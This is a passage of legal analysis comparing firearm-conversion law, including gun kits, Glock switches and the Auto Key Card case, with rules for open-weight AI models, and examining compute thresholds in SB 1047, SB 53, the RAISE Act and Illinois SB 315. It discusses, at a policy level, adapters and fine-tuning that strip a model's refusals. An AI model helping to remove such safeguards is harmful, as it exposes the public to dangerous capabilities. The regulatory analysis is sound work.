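Thomas relied on *Thompson/Center* in *VanDerStok*, but the two results are consistent because Thompson/Center's buyers could build a rifle outside the 1934 act, while Polymer80's could build only a firearm. A general-purpose AI model has far more lawful uses than the Contender kit, so a court that followed Souter's reasoning would hesitate to treat releasing the model as making the dangerous version. It might decide differently if the developer published the model with an adapter whose only use was to remove the model's refusals.

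Souter also thought it would be absurd to let a manufacturer escape the law by carving a warning against the illegal use into the shoulder stock. A licence that forbids dangerous uses of an open-weight model is a similar warning, so by itself it should not exempt the model from a convertibility test.

### The eight factors applied to an open-weight model

Suppose a law covers any AI model that will give a user working instructions for making a nerve agent, or that someone can readily convert to do so. A developer releases the weights of a model that knows the chemistry but refuses to explain it. The factors would measure the following:

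| Factor | Gun kit | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes or hours from opening the box to the first shot | Hours from download to the first forbidden answer, including unattended training |
| Ease | How hard the steps are and how often people fail | Whether one published program does the job, or the modifier has to experiment |
| Expertise | Whether the work needs a novice or a machinist | Whether the work needs a beginner with a guide or a machine-learning engineer |
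| Equipment | A hand drill or a milling machine | A home computer or a rack of specialised chips |
| Availability of parts | Whether the buyer can get what the box lacks | Whether suitable training examples or a finished adapter are public |
| Expense | The price of tools and missing parts | The cost of computing time and data |
| Scope | How much material the builder removes or adds | How much of the weights, or of the model's behaviour, has to change |
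| Feasibility | Whether the work would ruin the part | Whether the model still knows its chemistry afterwards |

Some of these factors carry over well to AI models. Feasibility is one, because a model that no longer refuses requests but can no longer reason is of little use, like a cracked gun frame. An examiner could check for this damage by comparing the model's scores on ordinary chemistry questions before and after the change. Expense is also easy to estimate, at least for a known method.

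Equipment is harder to judge. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes half a byte, the weights fill 1.4 trillion bytes, about 44 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte graphics card. Few people own that much hardware, but many could rent it for a day. Most of it would also be needed just to run the unmodified model. If examiners count all the equipment, very large models look hard to convert even though their users already have the machines, but there may be almost nothing to count if they exclude what those users already need.

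The scope of a change to the weights can mislead, since a small change may remove every refusal while a much larger one only improves the model's Finnish. It would be better for an examiner to measure the change in behaviour, but that requires a functional test.

Time, ease, expertise and availability of parts all depend on what other people have published. The first person to convert a new model may need a week of experiments, but if that person posts an adapter, everyone else only needs to download it. Home gunsmithing also became easier between 1968 and 2022, but that took decades. A model could be hard to convert at release and easy a week later, without the developer doing anything. Legislators could fix the assessment at the date of release, but developers would then have to forecast what methods other people will invent.

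The same difficulty arises with the materials a developer supplies. If a regulator took instructions into account, as ATF does, it might cover weights released with a fine-tuning guide but not identical weights released without one, even if the guide was easy to find online. Thomas's objection to the two pictures of the receiver would be stronger for AI models than it was for guns.

A statute could name a reference model, as the gun statute names the starter gun, and cover any model that is no harder to convert. Examiners could then test both models under the same conditions, which would avoid some of the guesswork O'Connor criticised. But the reference model would become easier to convert as tools improved, so the threshold would change unless the law also fixed the tools and budget for the test.

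### When the original is already covered

Under a convertibility test, if modifiers can quickly remove the refusals of a model capable of explaining how to make a nerve agent, that model met the definition on the day its developer released it. A person who later removes the refusals therefore doesn't create a newly covered system. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used similar wording for models that could be "easily modified" to show dangerous abilities.

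Thomas raised the same problem about guns. Judge Andrew Oldham of the Fifth Circuit had written that people can turn any AR-15 into a machinegun with cheap bits of metal, even a coat hanger. Thomas argued that if an object counts as anything it can readily be converted into, the owners of America's most popular rifle possess illegal machineguns. Gorsuch replied that the 1934 and 1968 acts have different wording, and that the government had said it did not regard AR-15 receivers as machinegun receivers. The machinegun definition covers weapons that someone can readily *restore* to automatic fire, which suggests a gun that once fired that way, while the 1968 act uses the word *convert*. But an AI law with a single broad convertibility clause would have no differently worded provision to limit it, and the clause could cover most capable open-weight models.

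Some people would welcome that result. The original developer would get no credit under the test for refusals that anyone can switch off, so it would have a reason to build safeguards that are hard to remove or to leave dangerous material out of the training data. But developers of useful models would have duties because of what a few strangers might do. Souter declined to put that burden on Thompson/Center without clear language from Congress.

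The test also exempts the wrong modifiers. Someone who spends millions of dollars giving a harmless model a dangerous ability has created a new covered system, because nobody could readily have converted the original, but someone who strips the safeguards from a dangerous model in an afternoon has not. A test based on compute would usually exempt the second person too.

Gun law has a similar gap. The seller of a covered kit needs a licence, but TechSpot reports that, according to ATF, people who make a gun for personal use generally do not have to put a serial number on it. A kit makes only one pistol, though, while anyone can copy a stripped model once a modifier posts it.

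Legislators can close this gap by regulating what people do with a product as well as the product itself. The Gun Control Act requires a licence from anyone in the business of making guns, so a person who finished kits and sold the pistols for a living would need one, even though the kits were already firearms. An AI law could likewise cover the original model and still impose duties on anyone who publishes a converted version. A hobbyist who posted a stripped model under a pseudonym would then be breaking a rule, but a regulator would still have to identify him to enforce it.

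## Pistol switches: the part, the person who fits it and the pistol's maker

The seller of a gun kit supplies nearly everything the buyer needs, so regulators can concentrate on one company. Responsibility is more spread out with pistol switches, small devices that make some semi-automatic pistols, usually Glocks, fire automatically. One person makes or sells the switch, another fits it, and Glock made the pistol, which was legal when it left the factory. Similarly, one person may publish an adapter that removes an open-weight model's refusals, another may apply it, and the company that trained the model may know neither of them.

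Conversion takes seconds and lets a handgun fire up to 20 bullets a second, according to the Department of Justice's *Commentary for Machinegun Conversion Device Model Legislation* (2025). Switches are also common. In November 2026 the sheriff's office in Hennepin County, Minnesota, announced that detectives had seized nearly 1,000 of them (O'Neal, *1,000 'Glock switch' machine gun conversion devices seized in Hennepin Co*, 2026). A pistol with a working switch fires many shots for one movement of the trigger, so it is a machinegun even on the *Cargill* majority's reading.

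### The part counts as a machinegun

Federal law treats a switch as a machinegun even if its owner has no pistol. Under the statutory definition, a single part counts as a machinegun only if it is "designed and intended solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon into one, while a combination of parts need only be "designed and intended" for that purpose.

Congress covered combinations of conversion parts in 1968 and added single parts in 1986, under the stricter wording "solely and exclusively". The likely reason for that wording is that one spring or pin may fit many guns, most of them legal, so without it a gunsmith could face prosecution over an ordinary spare part. Few people gather every part of a conversion set by accident, so a complete set is better evidence of purpose and can count even if some of its parts have other uses. Both tests depend on purpose, and a switch easily meets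 the stricter one because it has no other use.

A grand jury in Florida indicted Maxon Alsenat under this clause for possessing a conversion device. He pleaded guilty but argued that the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, covered him. The appeals court rejected that argument in *United States v. Alsenat* (Eleventh Circuit, 2026) and left his 24-month sentence in place. The trial judge had reasoned that such devices are accessories, not arms, according to Buckeye Firearms Association's *Eleventh Circuit*. On that reasoning, a device that the statute counts as a machinegun can still be only an accessory under the Constitution.

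Congress avoided the main difficulty with a convertibility test by regulating the part. It did not have to decide whether every pistol that accepts a switch is a machinegun, and millions of pistol owners could keep their guns without registering them.

At least 23 states and the District of Columbia have their own bans on conversion devices, according to the Department of Justice. Seven of those states and the District follow the federal definition, and eleven have separate prohibitions. The other five cover any part "designed or intended" for conversion, whereas the federal definition says "designed and intended solely and exclusively". In those five states, a part with lawful uses could count as a conversion device if the person who made or supplied it intended it for conversion. The change from "and" to "or" is easy to miss, and the department's commentary itself misquotes the federal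 clause with "or", though its model law has the correct wording.

Gun Owners of America's *The Ban on Machinegun Conversion Devices Is Archaic & Ineffective* objects that people can make switches at home or import them illegally from China, so the ban restrains only those who obey the law. The seizures in Hennepin County support the claim that people can still get switches. But the ban lets police act before anyone fits the switch, which they could not do if only the converted pistol were illegal.

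### What the owner has to know

A person who fits a switch usually knows what it does, but someone who buys or inherits an altered gun may not know what it can do. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court had to decide whether an owner who didn't know was guilty too. In Harold Staples's home, police and federal agents had found an AR-15 that someone had altered to fire automatically. Staples testified that it had never done so while he owned it and that he didn't know it could. The trial judge told the jury that the government did not have to prove he knew, and the jury convicted him of possessing an unregistered machinegun.

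The Supreme Court reversed the conviction 7–2. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, started from the usual rule that a person must know the facts that make an act criminal. The Court had earlier relaxed this rule for hand grenades, because anyone who has a grenade should expect the government to regulate it. But Americans have long owned guns lawfully in large numbers, so Thomas reasoned that simply having one gives the owner no reason to suspect it may be illegal. He also thought the prison term was too harsh for an innocent mistake. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that Staples knew his rifle could fire automatically, but not that he knew the law required him to register it.

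Justice John Paul Stevens dissented. He thought that people who own dangerous weapons should find out whether the law covers them, and that Congress had intended this. His argument has some force for a gun, because an owner can take it to a gunsmith. But an owner with no reason to be suspicious has no reason to go to one, and Thomas's rule does not protect owners who only pretend not to know, because a jury can infer knowledge from the circumstances.

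That inference is usually easy with a switch. Jaquan Bridges fired several shots from his car at police in Memphis, and after a chase officers found a Glock with a switch attached. He accepted that the pistol was a machinegun and challenged only the ban on machineguns. In *United States v. Jaquan Bridges* (2025), the Sixth Circuit upheld the ban, and his nine-year sentence stood.

### Suing the pistol's maker

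Glock does not make switches for its customers, and under federal law its unconverted pistols are not machineguns. Governments that blame the company have therefore turned to civil suits. Chicago sued in March 2024, and New Jersey and Minnesota followed in December. They argue that Glock has long known how easily people convert its pistols, could have changed the design, and kept selling them. Chicago said its police had recovered more than 1,100 converted Glocks in two years. Glock responds that it sells a lawful pistol and that criminals add an illegal part the company neither makes nor wants. Minnesota's suit was still under way in November 2026, according to O'Neal. *Jennings sues Glock gun manufacturer in first-of-its-kind automatic weapons case* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that Delaware's attorney general had filed another suit in October.

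A federal law, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, bars most civil suits against gun makers and dealers over harm that other people cause by misusing guns unlawfully. One exception allows suits over defective designs, but it is of little use against the maker of an easily converted pistol. If someone commits a crime by deliberately firing the gun, the act treats that crime as the only cause of the injury.

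A more promising exception applies when a company knowingly breaks a state or federal statute on the sale or marketing of guns and thereby causes the harm. Some states, including Illinois and New Jersey, have passed laws that require gun companies to take reasonable precautions, partly so that a breach will fit this exception. Chicago relies on the Illinois law. Gun companies argue that a state cannot undo a federal shield by writing a general duty of care into a statute. The industry's trade association is challenging New Jersey's public nuisance law, and a federal appeals court revived that case in September 2026, according to *Third Circuit Issues Major Ruling About New Jersey Law Targeting Gun Industry* (Edwards, 2026). The judges did not decide whether the law is constitutional (Janoski, 2026, *Appeals court revives suit over NJ firearms law*).

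The Supreme Court interpreted the same exception in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico had sued American gun makers, alleging that they aided illegal sales, and so broke the law themselves, by continuing to supply dealers who sold to drug cartels' traffickers. The Court unanimously ruled against Mexico. Justice Kagan wrote that aiding a crime means taking part in it and wanting it to succeed. A company does not do that merely by knowing that some dealers will break the law and doing too little to stop them. Nor did the makers aid crime by selling military-style rifles that cartels like, since many law-abiding Americans buy them too.

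This decision helps Glock against any claim that it is an accomplice of people who fit switches, but less against a claim that Glock itself broke a state law. In a separate opinion, Justice Jackson stressed that Mexico had not accused the makers of breaking any particular statutory rule themselves. When a claim rests on a general duty to act reasonably, a gun maker can argue that judges are regulating gun design without a clear decision by legislators. A state would have a stronger case under the shield law if its statute specified which design companies must stop selling.

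### Bans on convertible pistols

California passed such a statute, AB 1127, in 2025. Since 1 July 2026 it has barred dealers from selling pistols that contain a particular internal part and that a person can convert by attaching a switch, by hand or with common household tools, without further engineering or machining. This is a convertibility test, but much tighter than ATF's eight factors for gun kits, because an examiner can look for the part and try the conversion. But a manufacturer can avoid the ban by changing the named part, even if people then find another way to convert the new design.

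The Trump administration sued in federal court in Los Angeles on the day the ban took effect, asking the court to stop both the ban and California's list of approved handguns (*DOJ Challenges California's Sale Ban Glock-Style Handguns*, 2026). The judge refused to halt the ban while the case continued (Edwards, *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion*, 2026). Gun-rights groups challenged a similar New York law in August (Edwards, *New Lawsuit Filed Against New York's Glock Ban*, 2026).

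On 30 September 2026, Judge Kari Dooley blocked Connecticut's version of the law, which would have applied to pistols made from the next day onwards. She wrote that the state had not explained why a pistol made on 30 September needed no regulation when an identical one made a day later was too dangerous to sell. She also found insufficient basis for the ban in the history of American gun regulation, which the Supreme Court now uses to test gun laws. Hutchison (2026), in *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho*, reports that the state will keep defending the law.

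Dooley's point about dates is weaker than it seems. Safety standards for cars usually apply only to new cars, but that doesn't imply the old ones are safe. Legislators exempt existing products because replacing them is expensive and their owners bought them lawfully. A start date would have a stranger effect on open-weight models, because anyone could go on copying a model that its developer released the day before the law began, whereas old pistols are fixed in number and wear out.

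In late 2025 Glock announced a redesigned line, the V series, to replace many of its existing pistols. Gun Owners of America describes the new frames as incompatible with switches unless someone makes unauthorised modifications. The states can cite the redesign as a sign that a safer pistol was practical all along, but courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, because that might discourage companies from improving their products. Courts may allow such evidence if the company claims that no better design was possible. The redesign does not change the millions of older Glocks that people already own.

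### The etched cards

Kristopher Justin Ervin sold a product that was less clearly a part. His Auto Key Card was a metal card etched with the outline of a device for converting AR-15 rifles. He described it as a novelty, a pen holder and a "political sculpture", and later said he wanted to start conversations about how ineffective gun laws are. Matthew Hoover was paid to advertise it on his YouTube channel, CRS Firearms. Ervin sold about 2,000 within months, according to Law & Crime.

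Federal prosecutors charged both men with transferring unregistered machinegun conversion devices, and a Florida jury convicted them in April 2023. The trial judge had ruled that only a jury could decide whether the card was a machinegun, according to a Department of Justice filing. Several buyers testified that they had bought the card to convert their rifles, according to a government press release on ATF's website. AmmoLand's *Justin Ervin & Matthew Hoover (CRS Firearms) Found Guilty in Autokey Card Case* (2023) reports that four of the six viewers of Hoover's channel who testified in the second week said they never intended to cut out the card. Both accounts can be true, but neither settles what Ervin intended, and his advertising is better evidence of that.

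Ervin received five years and eight months in prison and Hoover five years. Their appeal reached the Eleventh Circuit in September 2025. AmmoLand's *Eleventh Circuit Hears Appeal in CRS Firearms AutoKeyCard Case*, a detailed account of the hearing that is sympathetic to the defendants, reports that Ervin's lawyer said one uncut card could not be a combination of parts and was at most raw material for them. The distinction matters because a combination does not have to meet the "solely and exclusively" test, so its seller cannot avoid liability by pointing to another use, such as holding pens. The defence also said that ATF's examiner could not get a device cut from the card to work as expected.

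The government compared the card to IKEA furniture, as Justice Gorsuch had done with gun kits, and relied on a remark in Hoover's video about satisfying an urge for automatic fire. When Judge Nancy Abudu asked about *VanDerStok*, the defence answered that finishing a Polymer80 frame takes far less work than making a usable device from the card. Chief Judge William Pryor then asked each side at what point a card becomes a combination of parts, and neither could tell him. AmmoLand reported no timetable for a ruling. Hoover moved to a halfway house after nearly three years in prison, according to AmmoLand's *Matthew Hoover Free from Prison* (2025).

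The government had a strong case about the object's purpose but a weaker one that it was finished enough to count as parts. Pryor's question exposes a gap in the conversion-parts clause, which specifies what a maker must have intended but not how complete the part must be. A metal sheet with an outline is closer to a part than a paper drawing is, but the buyer still has to cut it out, and few people would want a court to convict someone for selling a technical diagram.

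The defence also raised free speech. Gun Owners of America believes the prosecution violates the First Amendment, and Ervin's lawyer made the same argument about Hoover's videos. Pryor replied, correctly, that the amendment does not protect speech that is part of a crime, but this helps the government only if selling the card was a crime. Hoover could lawfully explain how automatic weapons work or campaign against the ban, but he could not lawfully take money to promote an illegal device. His case therefore depends heavily on Ervin's.

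### Whether model weights are speech

A file of model weights is even less like a metal part than the card is. Nobody can hold or fire it, and publishing it means sending numbers to other people. Opponents of restrictions rely on cases about encryption and other software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department refused permission under export rules. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him, reasoning that programmers use source code (the version people write and read) to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, so the ruling is not binding precedent. But the Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000.

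In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a public comment that used these cases to warn the US government against export controls on weights. They wrote that such controls might violate the First Amendment and obstruct scientific discussion. Rozenshtein (2024), a law professor who otherwise supports open models, disagrees in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He argues that even a skilled engineer cannot read meaning from billions of weights the way programmers can read source code, and that people publish weights mainly so that computers can run them.

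Rozenshtein borrows an argument from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who imagined an inventor explaining a new padlock by handing someone the lock. The lock conveys information about how it works, but every object conveys information about itself. If that were enough to make something speech, the First Amendment would protect everything. Rozenshtein gives a similar answer to people who call weights scientific data. The weights may record something about the training text, but their main use is to operate a model.

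This is persuasive about the file, but less so about what users do with it. Rozenshtein accepts that people may have a right to use a model even if its weights are not speech, just as a government could not ban a video game because players cannot read its machine code. He replies that most people use models over the internet and do not need the weights. That reply works for a general-purpose assistant but less well for a model without refusals, because companies that offer closed models normally train them to refuse. Banning the stripped weights might therefore cut users off from some lawful answers altogether.

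Calling weights speech would not make them immune from regulation. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that the First Amendment applied to a program for unlocking DVDs, but still upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did and restricted speech only incidentally. The same reasoning could support a rule against models that can break into networks, but not one against models that will write insulting jokes, since that rule would target the content of the text. A rule against models that will write instructions for making a nerve agent falls between these examples. It would target the text, but the government's reason would be that someone could follow the instructions.

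Federal law on bomb-making offers one narrower approach. It punishes people who distribute instructions for explosives or weapons of mass destruction if they intend someone to use them for a violent crime, or know that the recipient plans to. A similar rule for weights wouldn't punish researchers, or a hobbyist who has no particular crime in mind but posts a stripped model for anyone to download.

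Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible advice for legislators, who cannot wait for the Supreme Court to settle the question. When a government requires permission before someone may speak, courts have generally insisted on clear criteria, fast decisions and prompt access to a judge. Those protections would benefit developers whether or not weights turn out to be speech, and would place little burden on a competent regulator.

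### The same roles around an open-weight model

Someone who publishes an adapter that removes a model's refusals most resembles the seller of a switch. Legislators could regulate the adapter as a conversion part and leave the original model alone, but only if a law already regulated models without refusals. The conversion-parts clause for switches depends on a definition of the finished machinegun, which almost nobody may own privately. Many people also have lawful reasons to want a model without refusals. A toxicologist may have questions about poisons that the original model refuses to answer, a novelist may want help writing a convincing murderer, and a safety researcher may want to know what the model can do when it stops refusing.

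The two wordings in the clause still suggest a way to sort these tools. A general fine-tuning program is like the spring in the gunsmith's drawer. Most people use it for work unrelated to refusals, so a rule that uses "solely and exclusively" should not cover it. An adapter trained to answer questions about nerve agents is close to a switch. A publisher who bundles an ordinary training program with a set of forbidden questions and answers, and instructions for one particular model, has assembled something like a conversion set, and "designed and intended" would be the better test. An adapter that removes every refusal at once is harder to classify. It has one effect, but that effect helps both toxicologists and poisoners, so a purpose test gives no good answer.

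The person who applies the adapter is like someone who fits a switch, and usually knows what the change will do. People who download the result later may be more like Staples. A small company might build a product on a modified model without learning that an earlier modifier had removed the model's refusals. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken refusals by accident. Prison sentences should require knowledge of the feature that makes the model regulated, for the reasons Thomas gave. A duty to test a product before selling it could apply without that knowledge, because the purpose of testing is to find out whether the model has the feature. Stevens's view of the gun owner fits a commercial modifier much better than it fits a private user.

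The original developer corresponds to Glock. It releases a product with many lawful uses and may know that strangers will alter it. Under the reasoning of the *Smith & Wesson* case, that knowledge alone would not make the developer an accomplice, but the same reasoning might not protect a developer that promoted the stripped version. The comparison is imperfect. Glock could change the shape of its pistols, but developers have no equally simple way to make weights resist retraining. Congress also wrote the 2005 liability shield for the gun industry, so it does not protect AI developers from ordinary product liability suits. A state that wanted to copy AB 1127 could bar the commercial release of models that can be converted by named methods within a fixed budget. As with the pistols, developers might then defend against only the named methods.

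A hosting site has no close counterpart among these cases. It distributes files as a gun shop distributes guns, but it may accept uploads from anyone, while a shop chooses its stock. It also differs from Hoover, who took money to promote one product. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from civil liability as publishers of what their users post, but it does not block federal criminal charges. A duty to remove a file after a specific notice would suit a site better than a duty to examine every upload. Removal would stop further downloads at once, which makes it more useful than anything a gun shop can do after a sale.

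## American AI statutes: how they count changes to an existing model

Almost all American AI laws count training compute, and legislators have mostly not adopted the tests used in gun law. This leaves the problem of how to count compute when one company trains a model and another changes it.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, was the first American rule on powerful AI models. It covered models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance. These tasks included helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards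 to keep users from reaching these abilities.

The order did not define "easily", and nobody had to settle its meaning, because the duty to report to the government depended on how much computation was used to train a model. Until the Commerce Department chose other criteria, companies had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but later laws kept the 10²⁶ threshold.

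### SB 1047: new models and derivatives

California's SB 1047 addressed modified models in more depth than any American law since. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version counted a hazardous capability even if it would appear only after fine-tuning.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a covered model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning then became the new model's developer, with all of a developer's duties.

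Most smaller changes produced a "covered model derivative", which remained tied to the original developer. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies changed in ways unrelated to fine-tuning. The changes listed in the bill included giving a model tools and removing its safeguards. Therefore, even powerful scaffolding never created a new covered model.

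Under the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, the original developer had to plan tests for the risks of later modifications. It also had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives caused a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and that people could trace any such harm back to the model. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

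### A gap in the derivative clause

The clause on fine-tuned derivatives has a drafting flaw. In July 2024, according to Foley & Lardner's (2024) summary, the bill counted any copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations as a derivative. Legislators later added the $10 million condition to both definitions. In the final text, a fine-tuned copy is a derivative only if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million, so a copy fine-tuned for $10 million or less fits neither definition.

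As a rough estimate, suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Then $10 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, and 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $42 million. Read literally, the clause covers only fine-tuning that costs between $10 million and about $42 million, which very few modifiers could afford. If the chip's price fell below about 48 cents an hour, the clause would cover nothing, because 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost less than $10 million.

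Ordinary fine-tuning would fall into the gap, and so would removing a model's refusals by further training. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting weights by exposing the model to additional data, so removing the same refusals by editing the weights directly would probably have created a derivative, even if the two resulting models behaved identically.

A court might have read the clause more broadly, since legislators are very unlikely to have wanted to exempt the cheapest changes while covering unmodified copies. It could also have relied on the clause about copies combined with other software, because people rarely run a model on its own. But the wording confused even professional readers. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech described fine-tuned derivatives as those above both limits, which is how the bill defined a new covered model.

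The bill also did not say whether to add up successive rounds of fine-tuning. If one company used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a model and a second company used the same amount to fine-tune the result, neither would have reached the limit alone.

### The objections of open-model developers

Supporters of open models objected mainly to the original developer's duties. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that developers cannot predict every use of their models. She also warned that the bill's shutdown requirement would discourage people from building on open models they might later lose. Nobel and colleagues make a closely related criticism, that duties continuing after release may amount to a ban on release.

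The objection about shutdown does not apply to the final text of SB 1047, which required a developer to be able to shut down only the models and derivatives it controlled, not copies on other people's computers. The blogger thezvi also replied in *Guide to SB 1047* that the bill imposed essentially nothing on people who spent less than $100 million training a model or $10 million fine-tuning one, unless they ran a very large computing cluster. The bill excluded harm that the developer's creation or release of the model had not materially enabled, and harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

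These replies are weaker against the central objection, which is that the developer of an open-weight model has to judge before release what strangers will do to it. If anyone can remove the model's refusals in an afternoon, reasonable care would mean testing the model without them, and the bill prohibited release if that version posed an unreasonable risk. The critics were right that, for such a model, the bill amounted to a ban on open release. Its supporters could still defend that result, because only the original developer can prevent the harm.

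In his veto, Newsom instead objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That objection applies to any test based on compute, yet the law he signed a year later also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

### The three state laws

That law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, and to report serious incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Unlike SB 1047, it does not prohibit releasing a dangerous model.

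New York and Illinois have followed California closely. New York's legislators brought their Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closer to California's SB 53 before the governor signed it in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares the two laws. The legislators amended the RAISE Act again in 2026. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, adds yearly independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that this is the first such requirement in any state.

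All three laws cover a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. None has a separate limit for fine-tuning or a category of derivatives. Instead, they add later training to the total:

- **California** counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", in the words of Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). (Reinforcement learning is training by reward and penalty.)
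- **New York** uses the same list and refers to modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", according to the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.
- **Illinois** has New York's wording in the text its Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315 Engrossed*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the enacted threshold in the same way.

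### Whose compute counts

Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a start-up fine-tunes it with another 10²¹. The total is still above 10²⁶, so the start-up's version is also a frontier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the threshold as cumulative compute. But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", and it is less clear whether the start-up is one.

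New York defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the definition of a frontier model specifies. California's definition is the same. The start-up can argue that it used 10²¹ operations, one hundred-thousandth of the threshold. A regulator can respond that the definition of a frontier model includes the original training run, so the first developer's 2 × 10²⁶ operations count toward the start-up's total.

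The start-up has the better argument. The words "has used" describe what that person did, and would be redundant if everyone who modified a model inherited its original compute. The rule on adding up training also has an obvious purpose even if it covers only a company's own training. It stops a company from training a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, adding 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, and claiming that neither stage crossed the threshold. "The developer" in New York's wording seems to mean a company that carried out both stages itself.

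Illinois's definition leaves a regulator slightly more room for interpretation because it covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", without the words "has used".

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, provided that the original developer was not the frontier developer of a version made by an unaffiliated person. The modifier would be the frontier developer if it met the definition for that version. The clause did not specify whose compute the modifier should count. The text that the Senate passed two days later omits the clause, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no later amendment. The omission is weak evidence of what legislators intended, because a court could treat it as a rejection of the rule or as a sign that they thought the rule unnecessary.

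A model can also cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations when neither company used that many itself. If the original developer used 8 × 10²⁵ and the modifier adds 3 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which makes the result a frontier model. If each company counts only its own compute, this model has no frontier developer. The European Union avoids this problem by comparing the modifier's compute with the original developer's.

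### The original developer's duties after a change

New York's act requires a frontier developer to publish a report before it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The act does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so each of them sets its own threshold.

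No such report is likely when a stranger posts a stripped version, because the original developer did not release that version and the stranger is probably not a frontier developer. The original developer's assessment of its own release is more useful. Under the act, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify, and catastrophic risk includes any foreseeable and material risk that the deployment will contribute to a disaster. Before publishing a model's weights, a large developer should therefore consider what the model can do without its refusals.

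The act is less clear about who is responsible after an accident. A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents involving "its frontier models", but the act does not specify whether these include versions that a third party has modified. It also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

### Open-weight models below the threshold

This matters only if the original or modified model passes 10²⁶ operations, and many open-weight models probably do not. Kimi K3, with roughly 50 billion active parameters, would need about 330 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. Moonshot may have used many more for K3, and reinforcement learning adds to the total. Still, K3 could perform nearly as well as the best American models and fall outside all three laws.

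New York's original act might have covered Moonshot's K3. It counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. The amended act drops this rule, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. If White House officials are right that Moonshot distilled K3 from Anthropic's most powerful model, New York dropped the rule most likely to cover K3 a few months before Moonshot released it.

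### Revenue limits and small modifiers

The heaviest duties in all three states apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York first defined large developers by their spending on compute. Its amendment switched to revenue and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

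A small modifier therefore has few duties even if the original developer's compute counts toward its total. In New York, a start-up with revenue of $20 million would have to publish a short report with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It would also have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would not need a safety framework, and the act's penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large frontier developers. The same would be true of a hobbyist who posted a stripped model.

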